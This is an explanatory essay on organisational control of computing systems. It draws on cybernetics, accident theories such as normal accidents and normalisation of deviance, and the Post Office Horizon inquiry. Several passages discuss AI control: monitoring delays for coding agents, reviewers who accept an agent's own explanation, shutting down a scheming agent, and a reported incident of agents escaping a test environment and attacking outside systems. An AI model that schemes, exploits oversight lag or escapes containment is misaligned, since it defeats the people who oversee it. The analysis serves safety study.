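# Do organisations control the complex computing systems they run? The evidence, and how claims of lost control and surprise are judged

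## What it means for an organisation to control a computing system

An organisation controls a computing system when it can know what the system is doing, set what it should do, and stop or correct it in time to prevent serious harm. It loses control, temporarily or permanently, when it can no longer do one or more of these things in time. Banks, tax offices, hospitals and technology firms all depend on computing systems that no single employee fully understands, and many of those systems grew over decades from programs that different people wrote for different purposes. When one of them fails badly, people usually claim that the organisation had lost control and that nobody could have seen the failure coming. Both claims are hard to judge without a settled idea of control. Cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves, has had one since the mid-twentieth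 century.

### The control loop

In cybernetics, control is a loop that requires a goal, a way to observe the system, a model of it, and a way to act on it.

A bank that runs a payments system, for example, might have the goal that every payment reaches the right account, once, on the day the customer chose. The bank observes the system through counts and alarms, such as how many payments came in, how many went out, and whether the totals match. Its model of the system is what staff believe about how the system behaves, some of it recorded in diagrams and manuals and much of it only in their heads. An engineer needs this model to interpret a surplus of outgoing payments as a sign that the system is sending some of them twice. The bank then acts, perhaps by pausing the queue or undoing last night's software change. Because the action has changed the system, staff check the totals again, and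 the cycle repeats.

Any one ingredient can give way while the others hold. The totals may arrive an hour late, or the only person with the password to the pause button may be on a plane. The model is the ingredient that people most easily forget. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, took hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries and applied them to the coding tools that AI companies use internally. They note that many paths to loss begin with a controller whose picture of the system is wrong or out of date. (A wrong picture also makes for the deepest kind of surprise when the failure comes.)

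Under one recent definition, an organisation is in control if it can set goals that it could plausibly reach, and then reach them reliably. Reaching a goal does not count if it happens by luck or would have happened anyway. The organisation must also be able to drop or replace its goals. A bank whose thirty-year-old payments software cannot take on a new fraud rule has therefore lost some control, even though the software still does what it did before.

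Under this definition, loss of control is much older than advanced AI and does not require it. In 2010 ordinary trading programs, reacting to one another at high speed, briefly crashed the stock market. The pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon once drove the price of a single book above $23 million. None of these programs had anything like general intelligence. But the definition is so broad that, strictly, a shop that keeps missing its sales targets has also lost some control, and hardly anyone would use the phrase that way. The definition at the head of this page adds serious harm and a time limit, which excludes cases like the shop while still covering the long history of lost control before advanced AI.

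### Enough responses

A control loop can be complete and still fail because the controller has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the founding textbook of the field, gives the standard explanation, the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of distinct states something can be in. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many different responses as the system has kinds of disturbance.

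The reasoning is short. Suppose the bank reacts in the same way to two different troubles, say duplicate payments and payments to the wrong account. The same reaction to different troubles leaves different results, and at most one of them is the result the bank wanted. In the notation of *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, the rule is

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in the outcomes the controller cares about. K stands for buffering, meaning whatever soaks up disturbance before anyone has to respond. The quantities are logarithms, so subtracting one from another amounts to dividing the underlying counts. With eight kinds of trouble, two responses and no buffer, at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 different outcomes remain possible. A reserve fund that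 absorbs half of the variety brings the figure down to two. To hold the outcome steady with no buffer at all, the bank needs eight responses.

The law sets a minimum variety of responses but does not guarantee control, since staff with eight responses can still pick the wrong one. Only responses that the organisation will really use count, so a spare payments system that nobody has the authority to switch on adds no variety. For a minor service, switching everything off may be a single response that fits every problem, but a bank that halts all payments on payday harms its customers in another way.

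### Enough time

Carlucci and colleagues build time into their definition. They treat loss of control inside an AI company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure "within the time window required to prevent serious organisational or societal harms". Other researchers keep the phrase for permanent loss, or stretch it to cover brief lapses. Among the safety constraints in Carlucci and colleagues is one that the delay in detecting and intervening must be shorter than the "operational velocity" of the AI system. Read literally, that compares a delay with a speed. The comparison that does the work is between two lengths of time, and splitting the delay into its parts gives an inequality. Control fails when

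$$T_{detect} + T_{decide} + T_{stop} > T_{harm}$$

where the time to detect and the time to harm both run from the moment the trouble begins, the time to decide runs from the moment of detection, and the time to stop runs from the decision.

In an invented example, a software change makes a bank's system send some payments twice. An alarm goes off after 20 minutes. The engineer on duty sees the cause at once but needs a manager's permission to pause payments, and finding the manager takes 25 minutes. The pause then takes 10 minutes to work. The duplicates leave for other banks 40 minutes after the fault began, and the bank cannot recall them after that. The table compares this arrangement with two possible repairs, using invented figures in minutes.

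| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager must approve the pause | 20 | 25 | 10 | 55 | 40 | 15 too late |
| Engineer may pause alone | 20 | 5 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 5 to spare |
| Bank holds every payment for an extra hour | 20 | 25 | 10 | 55 | 100 | 45 to spare |

In the first row, only the original software failed. The alarm worked, and the engineer and the manager both judged correctly. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same pattern for AI, where staff order a shutdown after the harmful output is out because an approval procedure held them up or the warning sat in a queue. The example also suggests that control can vary with the time. If the manager takes 50 minutes to find on a Sunday night, the bank has less control then.

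Whether an arrangement passes depends heavily on what counts as serious harm, because that determines the time to harm. If the bank counts the first customer's duplicate rent payment as serious harm, that time is close to zero and almost no arrangement passes.

The sum is also a worst case, because it assumes that each step waits for the one before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, lists the steps as detect, understand, decide and intervene, but notes that they may overlap and that stopping a system need not wait for a full explanation. An automatic limit can halt payments as soon as the totals diverge, before anybody knows why, which almost eliminates the time needed to decide. But such a limit can also raise false alarms. Carlucci and colleagues count shutting down a system that is working normally as an unsafe action, and add that a false alarm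 can make staff slower to act on the next alarm.

The inequality is hardest to satisfy for AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code, with little step-by-step human direction. In the coding work that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, a developer gives the agent a task, and the agent writes code, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again. The developer then submits the changes for review before they join the company's shared code. A session may last a few minutes or a whole day. Drawing on what AI companies have published, Carlucci and colleagues describe monitoring that examines sessions after they end, with a person looking at flagged cases about 30 minutes later. If an agent does damage one hour into an eight-hour session and no automatic block catches it, a human reviewer will not see it for about seven and a half hours.

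*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety argument about shutting down an agent that staff have found to be scheming. Detecting the scheming and shutting the agent down both take time, and the agent's code could reach a product in the meantime. The remedy, which resembles the third row of the table, is to review the agent's code before merging it into the shared code. Nothing the agent writes then goes into use until it has passed review, so a slow human reaction matters much less. If a problem comes to light only afterwards, staff trace everything the agent has contributed since the last clean point, remove it and check it again.

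This seems right but incomplete, because control then depends on the quality of the review. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the reviewer usually reads the agent's own explanation next to the code, and so tends to confirm the explanation instead of testing the code. A check at the merge also comes too late to stop commands that take effect while the agent is still working.

### What control is not

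People can control a system without understanding every part of it. Ashby discussed what he called the very large system, one too big for anyone to specify fully, which people must therefore regulate without ever wholly knowing it. A model for control can leave out most of the detail, as long as it separates the situations that call for different responses. A payments engineer, for example, needs to tell a duplicate payment from a delayed one but doesn't need to know the physics of the chips. With only partial understanding, however, staff who can stop a system may take days to repair it. Charles Perrow's accident theory also raises the possibility that some systems are too complex for any workable model.

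Legal responsibility is also separate from control. A bank that rents its payments software from a supplier may have to answer to its customers for every lost payment, yet be unable to stop the software. The supplier's engineers may be able to stop it but owe the customers nothing. People build the machines and choose their aims, which is a good reason to hold someone to account. But it has no bearing on whether anyone could have recalled the money, so it doesn't support the common argument that people are in charge whatever the machines do.

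An organisation can control a system that has faults. Large systems run with faults all the time, and an organisation is in control if it catches them before they do serious harm. An organisation can also lack control of a system in which no part has failed. Carlucci and colleagues stress that hazards can arise from the way working parts interact, and they sketch how this could happen in an AI company over some months. In their sketch, staff grant exceptions to the rules on what agents may do and retire alarms that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the volume of code to review grows. Each change is reasonable when it is made, but together they shrink the safety margin. The sketch is based on public documents about how the work should be done, and Carlucci and colleagues say clearly that they have not confirmed it in practice.

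### Control without a controller

A bank can control its payments system even if no employee understands all of it, because the loop can run through several people. The operations team watches the totals, the engineers know the software, a manager can order a pause, and the board has settled how long customers can wait. None of them could run the loop alone, but together they can, provided that each passes on what the next one needs. One person's limited capacity then matters less than how well the group has divided the work. Dividing the work also makes the loop slower. The 25 minutes in the invented example result from keeping the knowledge and the authority in different people.

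Carlucci and colleagues used published safety frameworks, company reports and law to describe a typical AI developer, then looked for who held each power. They found a named officer who could authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody named as having the power to pause a model, restrict it or route work away from it. Such a person may well exist inside the companies, as the researchers acknowledge, but an outsider cannot check.

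Conversely, every participant can control a part of the system while the organisation controls very little. For example, booksellers on Amazon each had a pricing program that worked as intended, but together the programs priced a book so high that nobody would buy it.

### The evidence, and who gets to see it

Evidence on how far real organisations meet this standard comes from accident theories, public inquiries into government systems, regulators' findings against financial firms, technology firms' reports on their own outages, investigations of AI agents, audits and counts, and experiments. Most of it overrepresents failures, because nobody has a reason to write a public report about a fault that staff stop in time.

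This can greatly distort any estimate of control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two banks each had three public failures last year. The first also stopped 297 other faults before they did harm, and the second stopped three. The first bank controlled 99% of its faults and the second 50%, yet their public records are identical. The record also omits small failures that firms have no duty to report, so it can make control look better or worse than it is, and no simple correction will fix it. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they found. Estimates of likelihood need operating data that AI companies do not publish, and figures from the public record alone would give a false impression of precision.

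Published failures are still good evidence of how control breaks down, often in fine detail, but they don't reliably show how frequently it does. Audits and experiments are better evidence of frequency, at least when the investigators choose what to examine before they know what will fail.

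## What accident theories predict

Sociologists and engineers have argued since the late 1970s about whether good management is enough to keep control of a complex and dangerous system, or whether even a reasonably well-run organisation should expect a disaster. Most of their cases are reactors, aircraft and weapons, but people now apply the same theories to failures at banks and AI companies.

### Accidents that good management cannot prevent

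The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that an organisation running a certain class of system should expect accidents. He first made the case in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), about the 1979 partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, and then at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

The accident began when moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that fed cold water to the cooling system, as Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, a study of unavoidable failures. The backup valves happened to be shut, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the staff. A relief valve then stuck open while its indicator light suggested it was closed. The operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted, and all of it might have if a newcomer had not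 worked out the problem about two hours in. Perrow counts four failures in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), and staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. But they had no model of all four together, and a control loop needs such a model to work.

Perrow generalised from this case by classifying systems along two axes. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators did not plan and cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that operators have little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can reverse a bad decision a month later. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, everyone understands why. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine faster than anyone can make sense of them.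 Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it is an inescapable property of the system, however rare. Careful management makes such accidents less likely but cannot rule them out, so he wanted society to redesign, shrink or abandon the most dangerous systems.

He did not think most disasters were of this kind. He blamed large, avoidable mistakes for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl explosion and the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal.

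Perrow argues that safety devices do not solve the problem, because each one adds parts and connections, and so more ways for faults to combine. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control program in case one went wrong. Every software problem in flight testing came from the extra system that managed the two versions, while the control program itself worked perfectly. But engineers can also make a system safer without adding complexity, by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or putting slack between its parts.

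The harder objection is that nobody has a good way to measure the axes of Perrow's chart. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which Perrow concedes that he may have placed some systems according to a rough idea of how often they had accidents. To the extent that he did, the chart cannot also predict those accidents. The paper adds that the predictions look wrong. Perrow put nuclear weapons and airliners in the dangerous corner, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and airliners rarely crash. He rated mining as much safer, yet it kills many people.

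The mining example does not seem to be strong evidence against Perrow's theory, because he was predicting accidents that arise from unforeseen combinations of failures and regarded most mining accidents as ordinary failures of a single part. But this defence requires somebody to decide which accidents count, and experts disagree even about Three Mile Island. Perrow also cited a study of petrochemical plants that had measured both complexity and coupling and, he wrote, supported the theory. Leveson and colleagues argue more convincingly that complexity and coupling are properties of particular designs, not of whole industries. For example, if two banks run the same kind of payments service but one releases money instantly and the other holds it for an hour, only the first service is tightly coupled.

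Perrow also found some reassurance in computing. When the year 2000 arrived, many programs that stored years as two digits failed, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that his theory suits single systems with rigid internal links, and that the connections between such systems may be looser than he had feared.

### Organisations that seem to avoid them

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work for years with hardly a serious accident. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers. They found that no one on or off the ship could know every task that the flying required, so the crew divided the work among small groups that kept in touch with one another. The ship had a steep hierarchy on paper,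 but authority in daily work was flexible. Later work in the same tradition reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, and that at least three people shared control over the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane.

Karl Weick and colleagues distilled such findings into a set of habits. Members of high-reliability organisations dwell on small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch the work closely, practise recovery and let expertise outrank seniority. High-reliability research therefore predicts that a well-run organisation can avoid disaster almost indefinitely. Perrow thought there might be no way to reconcile tight coupling, which calls for fast decisions from the centre, with complexity, which calls for decisions by the people nearest the fault. High-reliability research offers the example of a carrier, where authority moves between the centre and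 the people on the spot as conditions change.

The researchers chose organisations that had good records, so it remains unclear whether the habits caused those records. An organisation with the same habits but worse luck would have been left out. Leveson and colleagues also argue that the systems were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control works in separate sectors and keeps planes far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers were on peacetime exercises, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. The technology changed slowly, and the staff understood nearly all of it.

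Few firms that release new software every week meet those conditions. The sailor's power to abort a landing is only partly a model for them, because a plane that breaks off its landing over an empty sea is almost always safer for it. An engineer who may pause a bank's payments without permission can do so safely on a quiet Sunday, but on payday the pause itself could cause harm.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

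The British sociologist Barry Turner studied the years before disasters. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and earlier work, he found that warnings had almost always built up, unnoticed or misread, during what he called the incubation period. An organisation may look well run during this period. Turner's theory predicts that investigators will find signs on which someone could, in principle, have acted, though he thought that doing so was often very hard in practice. The theory does not claim that disaster is inevitable.

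The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how capable people can look at such signs and not be alarmed. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers recorded the damage openly, but the shuttles came home, and each safe return made the next approval easier. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals could fail in the cold. By then, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the burden of proof had reversed, and those who urged caution had to prove the launch unsafe.

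Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as ordinary what it once treated as a warning. She concluded that NASA's managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and had not knowingly gambled with lives. She attributed this partly to structural secrecy, in which specialised jobs and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it even though nobody is hiding anything. Her theory implies that even a well-run organisation is at risk, because staff can follow every procedure while the standards within those procedures slip. It also suggests that outsiders should look for a written record in which the same anomaly moves from "problem" to "acceptable risk".

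### Working parts and failed control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, in nearly the sense used on this page. One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England whose computer regulated both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told that, if any fault occurred, the computer should leave its settings alone and sound an alarm. One day a sensor detected low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added the catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

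No component had failed, and the software did what its specification required. The design lacked a constraint that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve. Backup computers with the same instructions would have made the same mistake.

Leveson extends this reasoning up a hierarchy in which legislators set limits for regulators, regulators for companies, managers for operators, and operators for machines. People at each level need reports from below to know whether the limits hold. In her account of *Challenger*, the seals did not contain the gas, and at a higher level the launch process did not deal properly with the engineers' reports about the seals. The levels also work at different speeds. A technical standard can take years to change, and by then staff may be running a different system.

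Her theory predicts that a well-run organisation can prevent even accidents that involve no broken part, if someone works out the necessary constraints and keeps enforcing them. She argues that staff under pressure to save time and money will erode these constraints, but predictably enough that managers can watch for it. The theory seems more useful for designing a system than for forecasting its failure. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so accidents can rarely prove the theory wrong.

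### Well-founded beliefs that were false

Turner, Vaughan and Leveson all assume that someone could have known of the problem beforehand. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, denies this for a class of failures he calls epistemic accidents, in which an assumption behind the technology proves false even though engineers had good reasons to hold it.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands had reached 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot length of its cabin roof and walls tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and 65 others were injured, but the pilots landed the plane. Investigators found that salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of the aluminium skin, corroding the metal and straining the rivets until cracks formed around them.

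Boeing's designers divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with reinforcing straps between them, so that a tear would open one small flap and release the pressure gently. They allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, the worst they thought a broken engine blade could cause. They also expected fatigue cracks to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks in a line between rivets joined almost at once into a crack longer than 40 inches.

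The company had tested these beliefs. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They pressurised and depressurised another section 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life, and saw no major cracks. But that section was new, properly bonded and in a dry building, while the Aloha aircraft had operated in salt air for nineteen years. Downer argues that no test can reproduce everything, so engineers must choose what to include, and they base that choice on the theory they are trying to test. The cracks on the Aloha aircraft might have been a warning, but only to someone who already knew what they meant.

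He contrasts this kind of failure with Perrow's.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Chance combination of small, ordinary faults | A false belief that engineers had good reason to hold |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Same accident again | Unlikely | Likely, until engineers find the cause |
| Lesson for engineers | Little, since everyone knows that valves stick | A revised theory |

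Downer's theory, in the third row, is the most practical. It predicts that even a well-run organisation will be surprised by failures when it does something new, and that it will stand out by how quickly it learns from one failure before another system of the same design fails. In 1954, for example, a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over water, and investigators could not tell why. Within four months, a second Comet was lost to the same cause, metal fatigue.

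Aloha may not fit. The official investigators faulted the airline's maintenance, and the industry had long known that poor bonding caused cracks in some early 737s, so engineers could have thought to test a badly bonded fuselage in salt air. Downer replies that Aloha only illustrates his argument, which stands without it. He reasons that some accidents come from false beliefs and even the best knowledge is uncertain, so epistemic accidents must exist. This does not strictly follow, because every false belief that led to an accident might also have been careless, though that is very unlikely given how many reasonable beliefs engineers rely on. The argument does not show how common epistemic accidents are or how to recognise one. Downer admits that he has no rule for telling a blameless failure from a negligent one, so any organisation with something to hide can claim that its accident was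 epistemic.

### Two tests

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared how well Perrow's theory and high-reliability research accounted for accidents and near misses he had collected from the US nuclear weapons system. In 1979, for example, missile-warning computers reported a large Soviet attack after data from a training tape entered the system just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, cites this alert as the sort of coincidence that nobody could reasonably have predicted.

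Sagan found that high-reliability theory did worse than normal accident theory. Training was often ineffective, and units failed to learn from mistakes or drew harmful lessons because they were protecting their own interests. Perrow, who reports this verdict, is hardly neutral about it. Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could be evidence of either luck or sound defences. To decide between these readings, one would need to know how many safeguards remained each time, since an alert that four of five safeguards could still have stopped is more reassuring than one that got down to the last.

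Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, thinks both camps start their analysis too late. In his October 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, he argues that military software becomes dangerous during procurement and development, years before anyone uses it. Armed forces commonly buy it by the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the software in sequence. Its operators try it at the end, when it is too expensive to change.

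His opening example is the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. A timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was foreseeable, which does not fit Perrow's theory, and that the army could not have prevented it through a better culture.

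He then traced the causes of three accidents, which are a fairly demanding test because other writers had blamed them on complexity or poor training. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported that a climbing Iranian airliner was descending, then shot it down, killing 290 people. Their display gave the correct altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling, although an engineer with combat experience had fought for that feature during development. Official investigators wrote 153 pages about the disaster without mentioning the company that built the system. In 2003 Patriot crews in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft, after exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe. In 2017 ten sailors died when the USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker. The *McCain*'s crew steered by touch screens, which operators disliked and regularly switched off.

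Ding's fourth case went well. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software whose developers worked continually with its users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the developers had fixes in place within twelve hours.

This is good evidence that early decisions can remove control that operators never get back, but weaker evidence about how often this happens. Three of the cases are accidents, the successful one lasted 17 days, and Ding does not examine waterfall-built systems that have run safely. He also grants that some events fit Perrow's theory, such as the false missile tracks that appeared when Patriot radars worked close together. He compares his own theory with only two rivals and leaves out Vaughan's structural secrecy, which may fit Dhahran best. The specialists knew about the fault and the crews knew how long they ran the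 machine, but nobody put the two facts together.

### From reactors to AI developers

Several writers have applied these theories to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy use Perrow's axes and conclude that a normal accident is only a matter of time, because AI systems are complex and will increasingly act on one another directly. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from many of the same disasters. They argue that people usually knew of the hazards but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. Much as Leveson does, they also argue that high scores for a model on its own cannot establish that the whole system around it is safe.

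One of their AI examples does not fit the first claim well. A healthcare program chose which patients should get extra care, using past spending as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers worried about bias but did not see that their measure had introduced it. This looks more like a false belief than a known hazard that people ignored, although better-informed outsiders could have corrected it.

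Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed case. They draw four mechanisms from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the decay of independent oversight. They find all four at the leading AI developers, which race one another, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety staff from those who decide on releases, and largely set and check their own standards. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems. That incident shows that containment failed, but showing normalisation would require evidence that staff had seen similar warnings before and had come to accept them.

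The analogy depends on a link between the shared features and disaster, and that link is uncertain. All three historical cases ended in disaster. Perrow complained that after an accident, investigators blame whatever conditions they find and never visit the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 organisations in 100 have a disaster and that all 5 show the four mechanisms. If 85 of the other 95 show them too, then an organisation with the mechanisms has a 5 in 90 chance of disaster, or 5.6%, against 5% for organisations in general. Barkett and colleagues cite as support a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it covered, from aviation to healthcare. But the more widespread the mechanisms are, the less their presence helps predict which organisations will fail.

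They acknowledge much of this, writing that "consistency is not proof" and noting that AI developers discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, and that a faulty seal is much easier to inspect than a model's behaviour. They also propose a test. If developers are learning, their published safety policies should change after new safety findings. If standards are slipping, the policies should loosen after competitors act. Outsiders could start this test now because the policies and their revisions are public. The results will be hard to interpret when a rival's release and a new safety finding come in the same month.

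## Public inquiries into government systems

Barry Turner drew his idea of the incubation period largely from the reports of British public inquiries. Inquiries are good at tracing missed warnings because they can recover what people inside an organisation wrote to one another before anyone knew the outcome. Two recent inquiries dealt with government computing. In Britain, the state-owned Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over losses that existed only in its accounting system, Horizon. In Australia, the government used a faulty calculation to demand money from welfare recipients under a scheme that critics named Robodebt.

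### The powers of an inquiry

A British minister can set up a statutory inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 and sets its terms of reference, but the chair then works independently. The chair can compel witnesses to appear and organisations to hand over documents, and anyone who ignores a formal demand risks a criminal penalty. An inquiry can pursue a question that no party wants to raise, whereas in a trial each side chooses what to put before the judge. The chair cannot rule that anyone is guilty of a crime or liable for damages. The chair must also warn people before criticising them and consider their replies.

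The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, began in September 2020 without these powers, and the government made it a statutory inquiry in June 2021. According to its *Information sheet for media* (2025), it held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses in person and disclosed 2,283,717 pages of documents to the main participants. With that much material, investigators can often establish who knew what, and on which day.

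Australia's equivalent is a royal commission. In August 2022, the government appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to lead the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme under an Act of 1902.

### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

Subpostmasters, who are independent business people under contract to the Post Office, run most British post offices. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that its supplier, Fujitsu, had adapted from an abandoned project to pay welfare benefits by card. Fraser (2019), the High Court judge who later examined the system, explained how it worked in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)*.

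In Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, each customer's transactions had to add up to zero. If a customer paid £8.40 in cash for a book of twelve stamps, the branch's cash rose by £8.40 and the value of its stamps fell by the same amount. This is double-entry bookkeeping, in which a mistake in one entry shows up because the total is no longer zero. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared the count with Horizon's figures. If the branch had less than Horizon recorded, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster liable for the difference.

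Such a count can show that the cash drawer and the record disagree, but not which is wrong. Any of a software fault, a miscounted bundle of notes or a dishonest assistant can produce the same £100 shortfall.

### The receipts and payments mismatch bug

The mismatch bug appeared in 2010, soon after the Post Office moved its branches to a new version, Horizon Online. In an invented example, Horizon expects a branch to hold £5,000 and the subpostmaster counts £4,900.

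1. She prints a trial balance, which shows the £100 shortfall, and Horizon returns her to the screen for closing the trading period.
2. She presses the button to close the period. Horizon asks whether to move the £100 into a local suspense account, which holds unexplained differences, or to cancel.
3. She cancels, perhaps because she wants to count the cash again. Horizon returns her to the same screen but wrongly clears the £100 from what the counter shows.
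4. She closes the period in the same session. Her counter now shows no shortfall, but the central record of her branch still does.

The branch's receipts and payments now differ by £100, which double-entry bookkeeping should make impossible. Horizon showed no message about it, so she would notice only if she read the final balance report closely. The bug could also hide a surplus, and the subpostmaster might then lose money she was due. It affected 62 branches, two of them twice, mostly between August and October 2010. The Post Office told the court that the bug needed an unusual sequence of events. Fraser disagreed, because anyone with a discrepancy might reasonably press "cancel".

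The surviving documents show that the two organisations learned of the bug quickly. On 13 September 2010 a subpostmaster reported a discrepancy of £109, and Fujitsu opened a fault record three days later. *POL Training Q3 Review v1.2*, a note from Fujitsu to the Post Office, credited Fujitsu's own monitoring with finding the bug, but Fraser concluded from the fault record that the subpostmaster's call had come first. Fujitsu had a fix by 24 September. The Post Office's service desk logged the problem on 1 October and arranged a call with Fujitsu for 4 October, according to the Post Office's *Q16919737 Summary report Receipts/Payments mismatch* (2013). By mid-October the fix was ready to go out to branches.

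A month was a respectable time from complaint to repair, but the accounts of about 60 branches were still wrong. Fujitsu's *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes*, which the inquiry has published, discuss several ways to correct them. Altering the branch's own records might raise questions about "tampering" and about "changing branch data without informing the branch". The Post Office could instead adjust its central ledger and then recover or refund the money, but the notes list the risk that this might show branches "that Horizon can lose data". Or it could write off about £20,000 and leave the branch records alone, but then any subpostmaster who was owed a gain would not receive it.

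Horizon could lose data, but the Post Office continued to prosecute subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon's figures until the autumn of 2013.

On 7 February 2011 the BBC broadcast a documentary about subpostmasters whom the Post Office was pursuing for losses. The Post Office then asked its supplier, Fujitsu, for a written account of the receipts and payments bug, and Fujitsu produced *Receipts and Payments Mismatch* (2011). Letters to the affected branches were ready a few weeks later. The attachments to *Receipts and Payments issue* (2011), a Post Office email chain from March, include one letter for writing off a loss and another for paying money back. The Post Office eventually corrected most of the accounts by sending branches an adjustment. As far as Fraser knew, it did not acknowledge the bug until July 2016, when its lawyers answered the subpostmasters' legal claim.

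### Fujitsu's access to branch accounts

In one of the affected branches, Fujitsu put the correction into the accounts itself. It could do this because, from 2010, Horizon Online kept every completed transaction in a single central database, and the counter in the branch only displayed and added to it. Anyone with permission to write to that database could change a branch's accounts remotely. The older version had stored transactions on machines in the branch and copied them to two data centres.

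For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, but the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Support engineers sometimes need this kind of access to repair a damaged record. But if people outside the branch can change the figures, a shortfall does not show that somebody inside took the money, unless a reliable log records who made each change.

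The Post Office was in a similar position to the bank that rents its payments software. Fujitsu could correct the accounts that the Post Office relied on in court, and the Post Office could not be sure who had written them.

### The Horizon Issues judgment

About 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court (2019) ruled on the "Horizon Issues", an agreed list of questions about whether the Horizon system was reliable and who could change its data. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who were the claimants' barristers, report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled for the subpostmasters, a result nobody disputes.

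Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, mostly reasoned from Horizon's design. He thought that its safeguards would catch most errors and that any serious bug would affect so many branches that the Post Office would soon notice. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert witness, read far more of Fujitsu's fault records. The two nevertheless agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

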